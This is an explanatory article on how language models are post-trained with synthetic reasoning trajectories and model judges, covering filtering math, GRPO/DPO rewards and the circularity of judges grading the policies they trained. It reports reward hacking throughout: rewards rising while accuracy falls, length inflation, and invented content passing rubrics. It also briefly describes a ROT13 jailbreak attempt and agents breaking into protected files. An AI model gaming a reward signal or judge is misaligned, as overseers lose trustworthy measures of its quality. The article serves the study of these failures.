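# Synthetic reasoning trajectories, language-model judges and judge-policy circularity in reinforcement learning

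## What the pipeline is and where the circularity lies

Developers now train many language models on text written by other language models, and use still other models to judge which of that text is good. This happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, when developers train it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training, defines synthetic data as anything that comes even partly from another AI model. By that definition, almost every step of post-training now uses synthetic data. Models write the prompts and answers, label which of two answers is better, and check answers during training.

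The pipeline has four roles. A generator writes example solutions, and the policy is the model being trained. A training judge is a language model whose verdicts filter the examples or serve as the policy's reward, and an evaluation judge is a language model that scores the finished policy. One model can fill several of these roles. A policy that has learned to satisfy a judge may then be scored by that same judge, or by another with the same preferences. "Judge-policy circularity" is a descriptive label for this problem, not an established term. The literature mostly covers parts of it, such as reward hacking (a rise in reward that comes from exploiting errors in the reward signal) and preference leakage (inflated scores for a model whose training data came from a model related to the evaluation judge).

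### One task from prompt to trained model

In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks the model to act as a museum curator and suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. There is no answer key, so a judge checks the response against a rubric, one criterion at a time. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period and each with a note on its significance. It also has softer criteria for clear organisation and lively language.

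Suppose a developer wants a small model to do well on prompts like this. A stronger model, the generator, writes a dozen attempts. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including its reasoning, any tool calls and their results, and the final answer. The training judge scores each trajectory against the rubric, and the developer discards the weak ones. The small model, now called the policy, trains on the rest until it can write passable lists itself. It then makes several attempts of its own, called rollouts, at each prompt. The training judge scores every rollout, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward the kinds of answer that scored well. Finally, an evaluation judge compares the policy's answers with a rival model's on new prompts to measure how often the policy wins.

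None of those criteria covers whether the artifacts exist. A curator with a catalogue would notice that a vividly described bronze mask was made up, but a judge that does not look it up will pass it, and training will then make such inventions more common. If the evaluation judge does not check either, the inventions will also raise the final score.

### How the policy learns

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest step. The policy receives a prompt and a trajectory that passed the filter, and training raises the probability that the policy assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the trajectory. The policy learns to imitate the whole trajectory, so training gives a lucky guess in the middle the same weight as a sound inference.

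Reinforcement learning usually works on-policy, which means that the current version of the policy produces the text it learns from. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and the update makes high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less so. Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as maximising

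average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer and keeps it close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason matters for judges because developers trust the reward less as the policy moves away from its starting point.

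Many reasoning models turn rewards into updates with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy samples a group of rollouts; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes groups of 16. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

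Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing that probability. If a judge gives four museum lists 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy learns only from differences within the group, so adding 0.1 to all four scores would do no damage, but favouring one style among equally good answers would. If all the rewards tie, the policy learns nothing from the group, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups as one measure of how useful a judge is for training.

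Preference optimisation gets by without a score for each rollout. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

−log σ(β × (log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected))

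where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula follows from the KL-penalised objective above. The best possible policy under that objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to one prompt compete. The policy's own log-ratios therefore do the work of a reward model, and the update pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Whoever labelled the pairs, a person or a model, is in effect the judge.

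### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that outputs a single score. With verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on code the policy wrote. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers, and its judgments are used either directly as the reward or as labels for training a reward model.

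An automatic check leaves little room for dispute, but it works only for some tasks. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues point out in *RLLM* that it needs a reference answer, which is often difficult to obtain, and that even in mathematics and physics a simple rule cannot match some forms of answer. A judge can help there by deciding whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. The museum prompt has no reference answer, so the developer needs a reference-free judge, which sees only the question and the candidate answer. The same is true for summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a developer who had the true labels would use them instead of a judge.

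People could do the judging, but Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about the two methods, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. If this is roughly right, it explains much of the trouble with model judges, because noise tends to average out over thousands of labels but a consistent bias does not, and the policy can learn it.

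*DeepSeek-R1* describes this division of work. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards, because it had seen models exploit neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. No such rules existed for general helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

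### How judges entered the pipeline

The early work on self-generated reasoning used no model judge. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for each question, kept the attempts that ended in the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the cycle. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the origin of RLAIF, used a model as the judge. The judge saw two responses and one of 16 written principles and chose the less harmful response. The preference model that supplied the reward was trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with human labels for helpfulness. As a side effect, policies that trained for too long attached stock reassurances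 such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one 70-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and was trained by DPO on its best and worst. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as evaluation judge, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which they note may have helped. The reasoning models of 2025 went back to answer keys on a far larger scale. With rule-based rewards alone, DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Developers still used model judges for open-ended tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy network uses rubrics to score trajectories for tasks that are hard to verify, and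 reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though developers often document them only in part.

### Two loops

A judge can be used at two points in this process. In the training loop, the policy answers, the judge scores the answers, and an update moves the policy toward whatever scored well. The updated policy then produces the next answers. In the evaluation loop, the judge that trained the policy, or a model related to either one, grades the finished model. The developer takes the grade as evidence of quality, so this loop affects what people believe about the model without changing the model itself.

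Kenton and colleagues used a model judge for training but not for evaluation. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. In the baseline run, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell. They could see this because they measured accuracy without the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar divergence, measured with a stronger judge instead of an answer key. Constitutional AI also kept its training judge out of the evaluation, in which crowdworkers compared the finished models.

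The evaluation loop can arise even when no judge was used in training. For example, a model trained only on checked mathematics answers enters the loop when a sibling model grades the clarity of its explanations. The leaderboard that Yuan and colleagues reproduce is similar, whatever signals were used to train its models. GPT-4 judged how often two earlier versions of GPT-4 beat GPT-4 Turbo, and they won 22.07% and 15.76% of the time. Being related to the judge therefore hardly guaranteed a good result. But GPT-4 Turbo was related to the judge too, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge favours or penalises its own family.

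Full circularity requires both loops. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o to reward the policy on factual questions during training and to grade it on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. This is a mild case, because the judge had the correct answer both times and its own preferences had little room to affect the grade. Even so, the paper warns that a less capable judge may accept long wrong answers. The paper also reports results on a second benchmark graded by a Gemini model, which is outside the loop.

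Using a different model as evaluator does not settle the matter, since the two judges may be close relatives. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reserves GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation, yet one of its training judges is the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives some idea of what such kinship can cost. Its authors trained policies with various judges and graded them on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions marked criterion by criterion, with GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the training judges. They then regraded the same saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The policies that learned from a single judge came out as follows, in percent:

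| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |

The paper concludes that the rankings stay similar, and its own method, which combines several judges, comes first under both graders. The gaps between policies support this conclusion less well. Under GPT-4o-mini, the policy trained with GPT-4o as judge scored 0.27 points below the one trained with DeepSeek-v3.1. Under the outside grader, it scored 4.68 points below and was level with the weakest policy in the table. The policy with the largest drop was trained with a judge from the same model family as the evaluator, not the evaluator itself.

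GLM-5.3-Flash is also a language model, so the regrade shows that the two graders disagree, most of all about the GPT-trained policies, but not which grader is right. Determining that requires human raters or an answer key. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where language models supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, describes one such check. Its three authors rated 150 responses for harm without seeing the judge's scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluation judge agreed with the human raters at 0.786, and the raters agreed with each other at 0.807. The judge ranked the responses in much the same order as the raters did but rated some kinds as less harmful, so the authors rely on it to measure changes in harm during training, not absolute levels.

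## Generating and filtering reasoning trajectories

A training judge helps select the text that a policy learns from, long before anyone grades the finished policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on teacher-written trajectories as the traditional way to train agents (models that work through a task by calling tools), and reinforcement learning as the newer way. Many current recipes start with fine-tuning and then use reinforcement learning.

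### Deliberative alignment, step by step

*Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to know and apply the company's safety rules without paying people to write example answers. The procedure starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, which determines which part of the safety specification goes into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The model writes its reasoning and answer with those rules in its context. OpenAI then filters the results using scores from a reward model that is also given the specification. Finally, OpenAI removes the system prompt and fine-tunes on the remaining user messages, reasoning and answers.

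The method depends on deleting the rules from the prompt before training. The generator could copy the rules from its prompt, but the training input no longer contains them, so training can make the model more likely to cite a rule only by storing that rule in its weights. In a sample that OpenAI published, a user asks o1 for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site. The request is encoded in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and the user asks for a reply in plain text. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, only the judge read the principles, and the policy had to infer them from the judge's preferences.

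The same reward model, again given the specification, then provides the reward for reinforcement learning, so one judge both filters the training data and scores the policy. If it applied a rule too strictly, needless refusals would pass the filter, the policy would learn to write them, and reinforcement learning would reward more of them. OpenAI's results are evidence against a gross error of this kind, since o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious prompts and at answering harmless ones. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

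A specification can also yield preference pairs. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's published model specification and has an attacker model try to provoke a defender model into breaking them. When a judge finds a violation, the offending answer becomes the rejected answer in a DPO pair, and the target model writes the preferred one with the rules in view. Average rule compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. The method trains on answers that a filter would discard. However, the judge does not check the preferred answers, which the method assumes are compliant because the target model could see the rules when writing them.

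### Prompts and rollouts

A filter can only choose among existing attempts, so the prompts matter a lot, and developers of agents put much of their effort into them. In *OpenSearch-VL*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) train an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. They follow a chain of two to four links between Wikipedia articles and have GPT-4o write a question whose answer lies at the end. They then replace the names along the chain with vague descriptions, and the subject of the first article with a picture. They discard the questions that a fixed model, Qwen3-VL-32B, can answer without tools, and then those it can answer with a single image search. When they skipped this difficulty filter, the fine-tuned model's average over three benchmarks fell from 64.6 to 56.4.

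*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks for a command-line agent, starting from only a list of domains such as networking or version control. A language model receives a system prompt about the domain, followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, and continues with a message that a user might have written. For the reinforcement learning stage, further model calls turn such messages into working exercises with input files, a reference solution and tests. Because the model writes the tests after the solution, they may accept only that solution. Its instructions therefore require it to try to pass each test with empty or hard-coded output, and then to check that a different valid approach would still pass.

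*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) studies how much access an agent should grant when it hands part of a job to another agent. The training tasks come from Agent Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for agents. From each Skill, the model GLM-5.2 derives a task and a step-by-step procedure, including the tools and files each step needs. GLM-5.2 then performs the task with the procedure in view, and the developers remove the procedure before training, much as OpenAI removes the specification. OpenAI wants the reasoning to cite the rules, but in the permissions data a trace that mentioned its hidden instructions would be defective, and the judge fails trajectories that read as unnatural or "meta-level".

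Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each question five times with real search tools. Repeated attempts produce usable trajectories for more questions. If the model succeeds one time in ten, one attempt yields something usable for 10% of questions, and five attempts do so for 41%. Repeated sampling also tilts the data toward easy questions, an effect that a difficulty filter counteracts. When a developer keeps everything that passes, five attempts at a question with an 80% pass rate contribute four trajectories on average, while five attempts at a question with a 10% pass rate contribute half of one.

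### What the filter does to the data

The simplest filter compares the final answer with a known one, as STaR did. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o for the comparison. Keeping some samples from a distribution and discarding others by a fixed rule is known as rejection sampling, and its effect is easy to write down. Let q(τ | x) be the probability that the generator produces trajectory τ on prompt x, and a(x, τ) the probability that the filter accepts it. The kept trajectories then follow the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance:

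q(τ | x, accepted) = q(τ | x) × a(x, τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate on that prompt. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy toward this distribution. A trajectory that the generator never writes stays at zero, however highly the judge would have rated it. And any feature that raises the chance of acceptance becomes more common in the data, whether or not it has to do with quality. If a judge accepts confident wrong answers twice as often as hesitant wrong ones, the ratio of confident to hesitant among the wrong answers doubles, before the policy has earned a single reward.

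The same rule gives the share of kept traces that are correct, or the purity of the data. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, s the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. Then

purity = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones keeps 285 correct traces and 280 wrong ones, so about 50% of the training data is correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 5% would cut the wrong traces to 35 and raise the correct share to about 89%. Accepting every correct trace while leaving the false-positive rate at 40% would raise the correct share only from about 50% to 52%.

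The table gives the purity for a judge that accepts 95% of correct traces.

| Correct before filtering | f = 40% | f = 20% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 70% | 85% | 92% | 98% |

Filtering is least reliable on hard prompts, where developers most want new data. When only one attempt in twenty is correct, even a judge with a 5% false-positive rate accepts about as many wrong traces as right ones. Resampling until a trace passes makes the problem worse. If the generator cannot solve a prompt and the developer allows up to eight attempts, the same judge accepts a wrong trace for 34% of such prompts (1 − 0.95⁸), assuming its verdicts are independent.

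Developers usually report how many trajectories they kept, but that number is a poor guide to how many of the kept trajectories are correct. For the permissions data, GLM-5.2 judged the trajectories it had generated, this time without seeing the procedure, and passed 2,871 of 4,413, or 65%. It found 895 with a wrong or incomplete result, 431 that did not really carry out the Skill, 385 that were unnatural and 129 that broke into protected files, with some failing on several counts. A perfect judge would keep 65% if the generator succeeded 65% of the time. A judge that accepts 95% of correct trajectories and 40% of wrong ones would also keep 65% if the generator succeeded about 45% of the time, but about a third of the kept trajectories would then be wrong.

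The developers also had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 trajectories sampled at random before filtering, and it agreed with GLM-5.2 on 91% of them. This is well above the roughly 55% expected if each judge accepted 65% of trajectories at random, although with only 100 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. The agreement is evidence that the judgments are correct only to the extent that the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

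The developers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the filtered trajectories and another on a random, unfiltered selection. They then measured how precisely each copy granted access to files on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing other agents. Precision was 35.4% before training, 59.5% after training with the filter and 30.5% after training without it. Unfiltered training thus made the agent less precise, even though it raised task completion from 45.0% to 49.2%. With the filter, task completion reached 56.6%. GLM-5.2's verdicts were evidently good enough to be useful, whatever the exact purity of the filtered data.

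### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Purity has so far meant the share of traces with a correct result. But fine-tuning also trains the model on the reasoning, which an answer key does not check. If a generator solves 30% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test by sound reasoning and guesses the rest, a quarter of its guesses, or 17.5% of all attempts, will be correct. Even with a flawless answer key, only 63% of the traces kept will contain sound reasoning. Adding a process judge, which examines the reasoning behind an answer, can help even if the judge is weak. One that passes 95% of the sound traces and 40% of the lucky guesses would raise the share of sound traces to 80%.

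An agent's trace can also contain a correct answer that its tool calls did not help produce. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, train models to crop, enlarge and otherwise inspect images. A strong teacher can often answer from the original image but calls the tool anyway because its instructions encourage it to. The resulting trace passes an answer check and may well pass a process judge too, since the crop looks relevant. The student then learns to associate tool calls with right answers.

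Xiang and colleagues therefore test whether the tool calls are useful. A fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, tries the question four times with the image alone, then four more times with the teacher's tool calls and their results added, but without the teacher's reasoning or answer. A correct trajectory stays in the data only if the tool results raise this model's success rate by at least 25 percentage points, or one extra success in four. With the training budget fixed, filtering for correctness alone scored 1.7 points lower than using both criteria, and filtering for usefulness alone scored 3.4 points lower, so the correctness filter contributes more. The usefulness filter is attractive because it doesn't need a model to judge the reasoning, although some of the tasks still need a model to grade the answer.

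Most pipelines also check the process that led to the answer. For OpenSearch-VL, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the answers, then GPT-5.4 to judge how the agent used its tools, whether its reasoning fit what the tools returned, and whether it kept repeating itself to no effect. They kept 36,592 trajectories that passed both judges, with an average of 6.3 rounds of tool use. Their data experiments remove the difficulty filter but never the process judge alone, so the judge's contribution is unknown.

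For their fine-tuning data, Peng and colleagues filter on conduct. Their judge applies four criteria:

- Adaptability: the agent changes its approach after an error and does not repeat the failing command.
- Groundedness: it heeds error messages and verifies that a step worked.
- Persistence: it looks for a workaround when it meets an obstacle.
- Explicit refusal: any trajectory in which the agent declines the task goes.

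This left 11,255 trajectories, averaging 27.4 turns each, written by two MiniMax models. The criteria don't include success, so a trajectory can be kept if the agent struggles intelligently but fails. This may be sensible for teaching recovery from errors, but it also gives the student wrong endings to imitate. Training on the data raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 3.5% to 21.5%. A filter enforces whatever its author counts as good work. The rule on refusals, for example, would remove the kind of trace that deliberative alignment is designed to produce.

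Some trajectories contain no reasoning to judge, because companies often withhold the reasoning of their proprietary models and records of people at work contain only their actions. Training on actions alone can make a model much worse. In *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 18.35% to 3.33%. *CoT-Factory* therefore trains a small model to write the missing reasoning from the history so far and the action that came next. This small model's training examples come from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which generated its own reasoning and action at 70,724 points along recorded trajectories.

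An alternative is to have an open model reason forward from the history and keep its reasoning only when it leads to the recorded action. This worked for 40.7% of steps on the first try and 73.7% within eight tries, and took 1,243 GPU hours. The reconstruction model passed the quality check for 89.4% of steps on the first try and 99.8% within eight, and took 623 GPU hours. A student model trained on its output scored 26.96%, close to the 28.46% achieved with the original reasoning.

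Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of judging the reconstructed reasoning on a subset of 50 tasks. In the first, a language model assessed the text as a whole. The student scored 31.3% without a judge and 30.6% with this one, which sometimes reversed its verdict when asked again about the same text. In the purity formula, a judge whose verdicts hardly depend on the quality of the text has s close to f, so the purity stays near p. In the second method, a model extracted each problem and plan mentioned in the reasoning, with its supporting analysis, and checked them one at a time against the recorded history. The student scored 37.3% with this method.

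Some earlier methods take the shortcut of rating reasoning by how probable it makes the recorded action, but Zhu and colleagues show cases in which the higher-rated reasoning contains arithmetic errors or misreads the state of the task. A student trained on reasoning selected this way scored 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the untrained model. A high pass rate does not guarantee useful data either. More than 99% of steps passed within eight attempts at sampling temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0, but the student scored 31.3% with data generated at 0.3, a low setting that makes the output more uniform, and 38.0% with data generated at 1.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among the traces, which a judge that sees one trace at a time cannot assess.

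A more basic doubt about reconstructed reasoning is that the model writes it already knowing the action, so it offers a plausible justification that need not be the original agent's reason. Judges have a similar weakness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that model judges can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, which they attribute to training and testing judges on their verdicts alone. They propose measuring rationale consistency, which compares a judge's reasoning with that of human evaluators. Agreement with people on which answer is better does not show that a process judge can follow an argument.

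### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on the traces that pass the filters lets reinforcement learning start from a policy that already succeeds some of the time, so fewer groups of rollouts receive identical rewards. For the 8-billion-parameter version of OpenSearch-VL, fine-tuning raised the average on three benchmarks from 53.7 to 64.6. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions held back from fine-tuning then raised it to 71.8.

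Reinforcement learning reused the judges from the filtering stage. GPT-4o, which had filtered the answers, supplied the main part of the reward and also scored the final benchmarks. GPT-5.4 supplied a smaller part by rating the agent's search queries on the same four-part rubric it had used as a filter. This is another mild case of circularity, since GPT-4o is given the reference answer each time. But if it wrongly counts some kind of vague answer as a match, that answer passes the filter, earns the reward and raises the published score. Peng and colleagues switch to a different signal at this stage. They run the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter policy twice in each of 602 exercises, count how many tests each attempt passes, and use the better and worse attempts as a preference pair. A model wrote the tests, but running them does not require a model judge. Training on these pairs brought further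 gains on two of their three benchmarks.

A policy may not fully adopt the behaviour its training traces were filtered for. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied deliberative alignment to open models, using seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The same safety classifier, Llama-3-Guard-8B, filtered the traces and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers also harmed their students' general performance. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

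The students learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful answers, often to prompts for which most of their other samples were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang traced these lapses to the model that each student had been before training. They ran every answer through the student's earlier and later versions and found that the two versions' internal representations were more similar on harmful answers than on safe ones. Choosing, from eight samples, the answer on which the representations differed most cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but somewhat reduced general ability. The same method cut the rate by 22% to 48% in students that had also been through reinforcement learning. The filter had screened only the teacher's writing, whereas in reinforcement learning the judge scores the student's own answers, but this did not remove the behavior from before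 training either.

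## Turning a judge's verdict into a training reward

GRPO requires a numerical reward for every rollout, but a judge produces text. The developer has to choose what to ask the judge, how to convert its reply into a number and how many calls to make. Ties matter more here than in an ordinary evaluation, because the policy learns only from reward differences within a group of rollouts. If seven of eight responses satisfy a criterion, a judge that answers "true" for all eight is right 87.5% of the time, but the policy learns nothing from the group because every response gets the same reward.

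### Reward formats and their cost

Pointwise scoring is the cheapest format. The judge reads the prompt and one response and gives a score, say from 0 to 9, so a group of G rollouts takes G calls. With only ten possible scores, many rollouts tie. But the judge also assigns a probability to every score it could have given, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses these probabilities to compute an expected score:

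r(y) = Σ s × p(s)

where s runs over the possible scores and p(s) is the judge's probability for each, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one response, and 60% on a 7 and 40% on a 6 for another. Both get a 7 if the developer takes the likeliest score, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

A judge's expected score carries information that its single likeliest score loses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two against human preferences and found the expected score more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses out of nine, the likeliest scores tied on 35% of pairs, but the expected score still identified the preferred response in 69% of those pairs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores using the whole distribution usually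 beat the single likeliest score, though the best scoring range varied with the judge and the dataset.

A judge's probability that an answer is correct can also serve as the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked such a reward on 25,600 samples from a policy in training. Its calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. Calibration error is roughly the gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were correct. The better calibration only partly led to a better policy, because in some groups neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

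Another way to get a finer score is to ask the same judge m times and average the votes:

r(y) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

Judging each of G responses m times takes m × G calls. Averaging m independent votes divides the variance of the noise by m but does not reduce bias. A majority vote can make an error worse. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, the average vote approaches 0.6, but a majority of nine votes accepts the answer 73% of the time. When a judge scores without reasoning, a single call gives the expected score, which is the value that the average of repeated samples would approach. Repeated votes are more useful when the judge reasons afresh before each one.

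Even then the gain can be small. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training judges, sampled 32 judgments for each pair of answers and combined them into one verdict. Accuracy rose by at most about 1.5 points on a general benchmark, so most of the judge's errors there were probably consistent across samples. *RLAnything* (2026) uses voting outside the reward, taking the majority of eight judgments by a stronger model as the correct label when it tests its reward models.

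Pairwise judging replaces the absolute score with comparisons between rollouts. The reward is the share of the other rollouts that a response beats:

r(yᵢ) = (number of rollouts j ≠ i that yᵢ beats) / (G − 1)

Comparing every pair in a group of G answers once takes G(G − 1)/2 judge calls. Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second, so careful developers run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one. Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, and the reward curve cannot show whether the policy is improving. The paper therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. When the answers in a group are equally good, forcing the judge to choose still gives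 them different rewards, and the policy learns whatever incidental preference decided the comparisons.

Whitehouse and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer judge calls in *RLLM*. They pick one of the G rollouts at random as a pivot and compare it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 2(G − 1) calls. The judge scores both responses from 0 to 10, and the pivot receives its average score. They also tried showing the judge longer lists of responses at once. More judging raised win rates on a benchmark's hard prompts, but gains in the other categories mostly levelled off at pairwise comparison.

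A rubric reward combines separate verdicts on K criteria, each with a weight:

r(y) = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here zₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise, and a negative weight marks a fault. For the museum prompt, suppose a developer gives 5 points for listing exactly five artifacts, 3 for covering different cultures and periods, 2 for notes on significance and −5 for inventing an artifact. A list that meets the first three criteria but includes an invented mask scores (10 − 5)/10, or 0.5, if the judge notices the invention, and 1 if the judge misses it.

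Some developers reword each fault as the absence of that fault ("invents no artifacts") and make its weight positive. The same list then scores 10/15, or 0.67. This has no effect on GRPO because, for any one prompt, the new score is a linear rescaling of the old one, and the advantage formula cancels out the rescaling.

The table gives the number of judge calls for one group of rollouts.

| Reward format | Calls per group | G = 8 | G = 16 |
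|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | G | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise with a pivot, both orders | 2(G − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| Average of four votes | 4G | 32 | 64 |
| All pairs, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Rubric of eight criteria, judged separately | 8G | 64 | 128 |

Grading with rubrics is expensive enough that developers look for smaller judges. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict on one criterion from the same model: having the model write the verdict, comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and training a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and science questions, agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts (where 1 is perfect) was 0.443 for written verdicts, 0.449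 for the probabilities and 0.835 for the probe. The small model's activations evidently contained information about the criteria that its written verdicts did not reliably express.

Training with the probe as judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so at best it can reproduce GPT-4o's judgments with less compute. When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of those labels by hand on a general-purpose dataset, they agreed with about 91% by weight. Most disagreements concerned soft criteria such as completeness and clarity, which are the reason for using a judge.

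### What the judge sees

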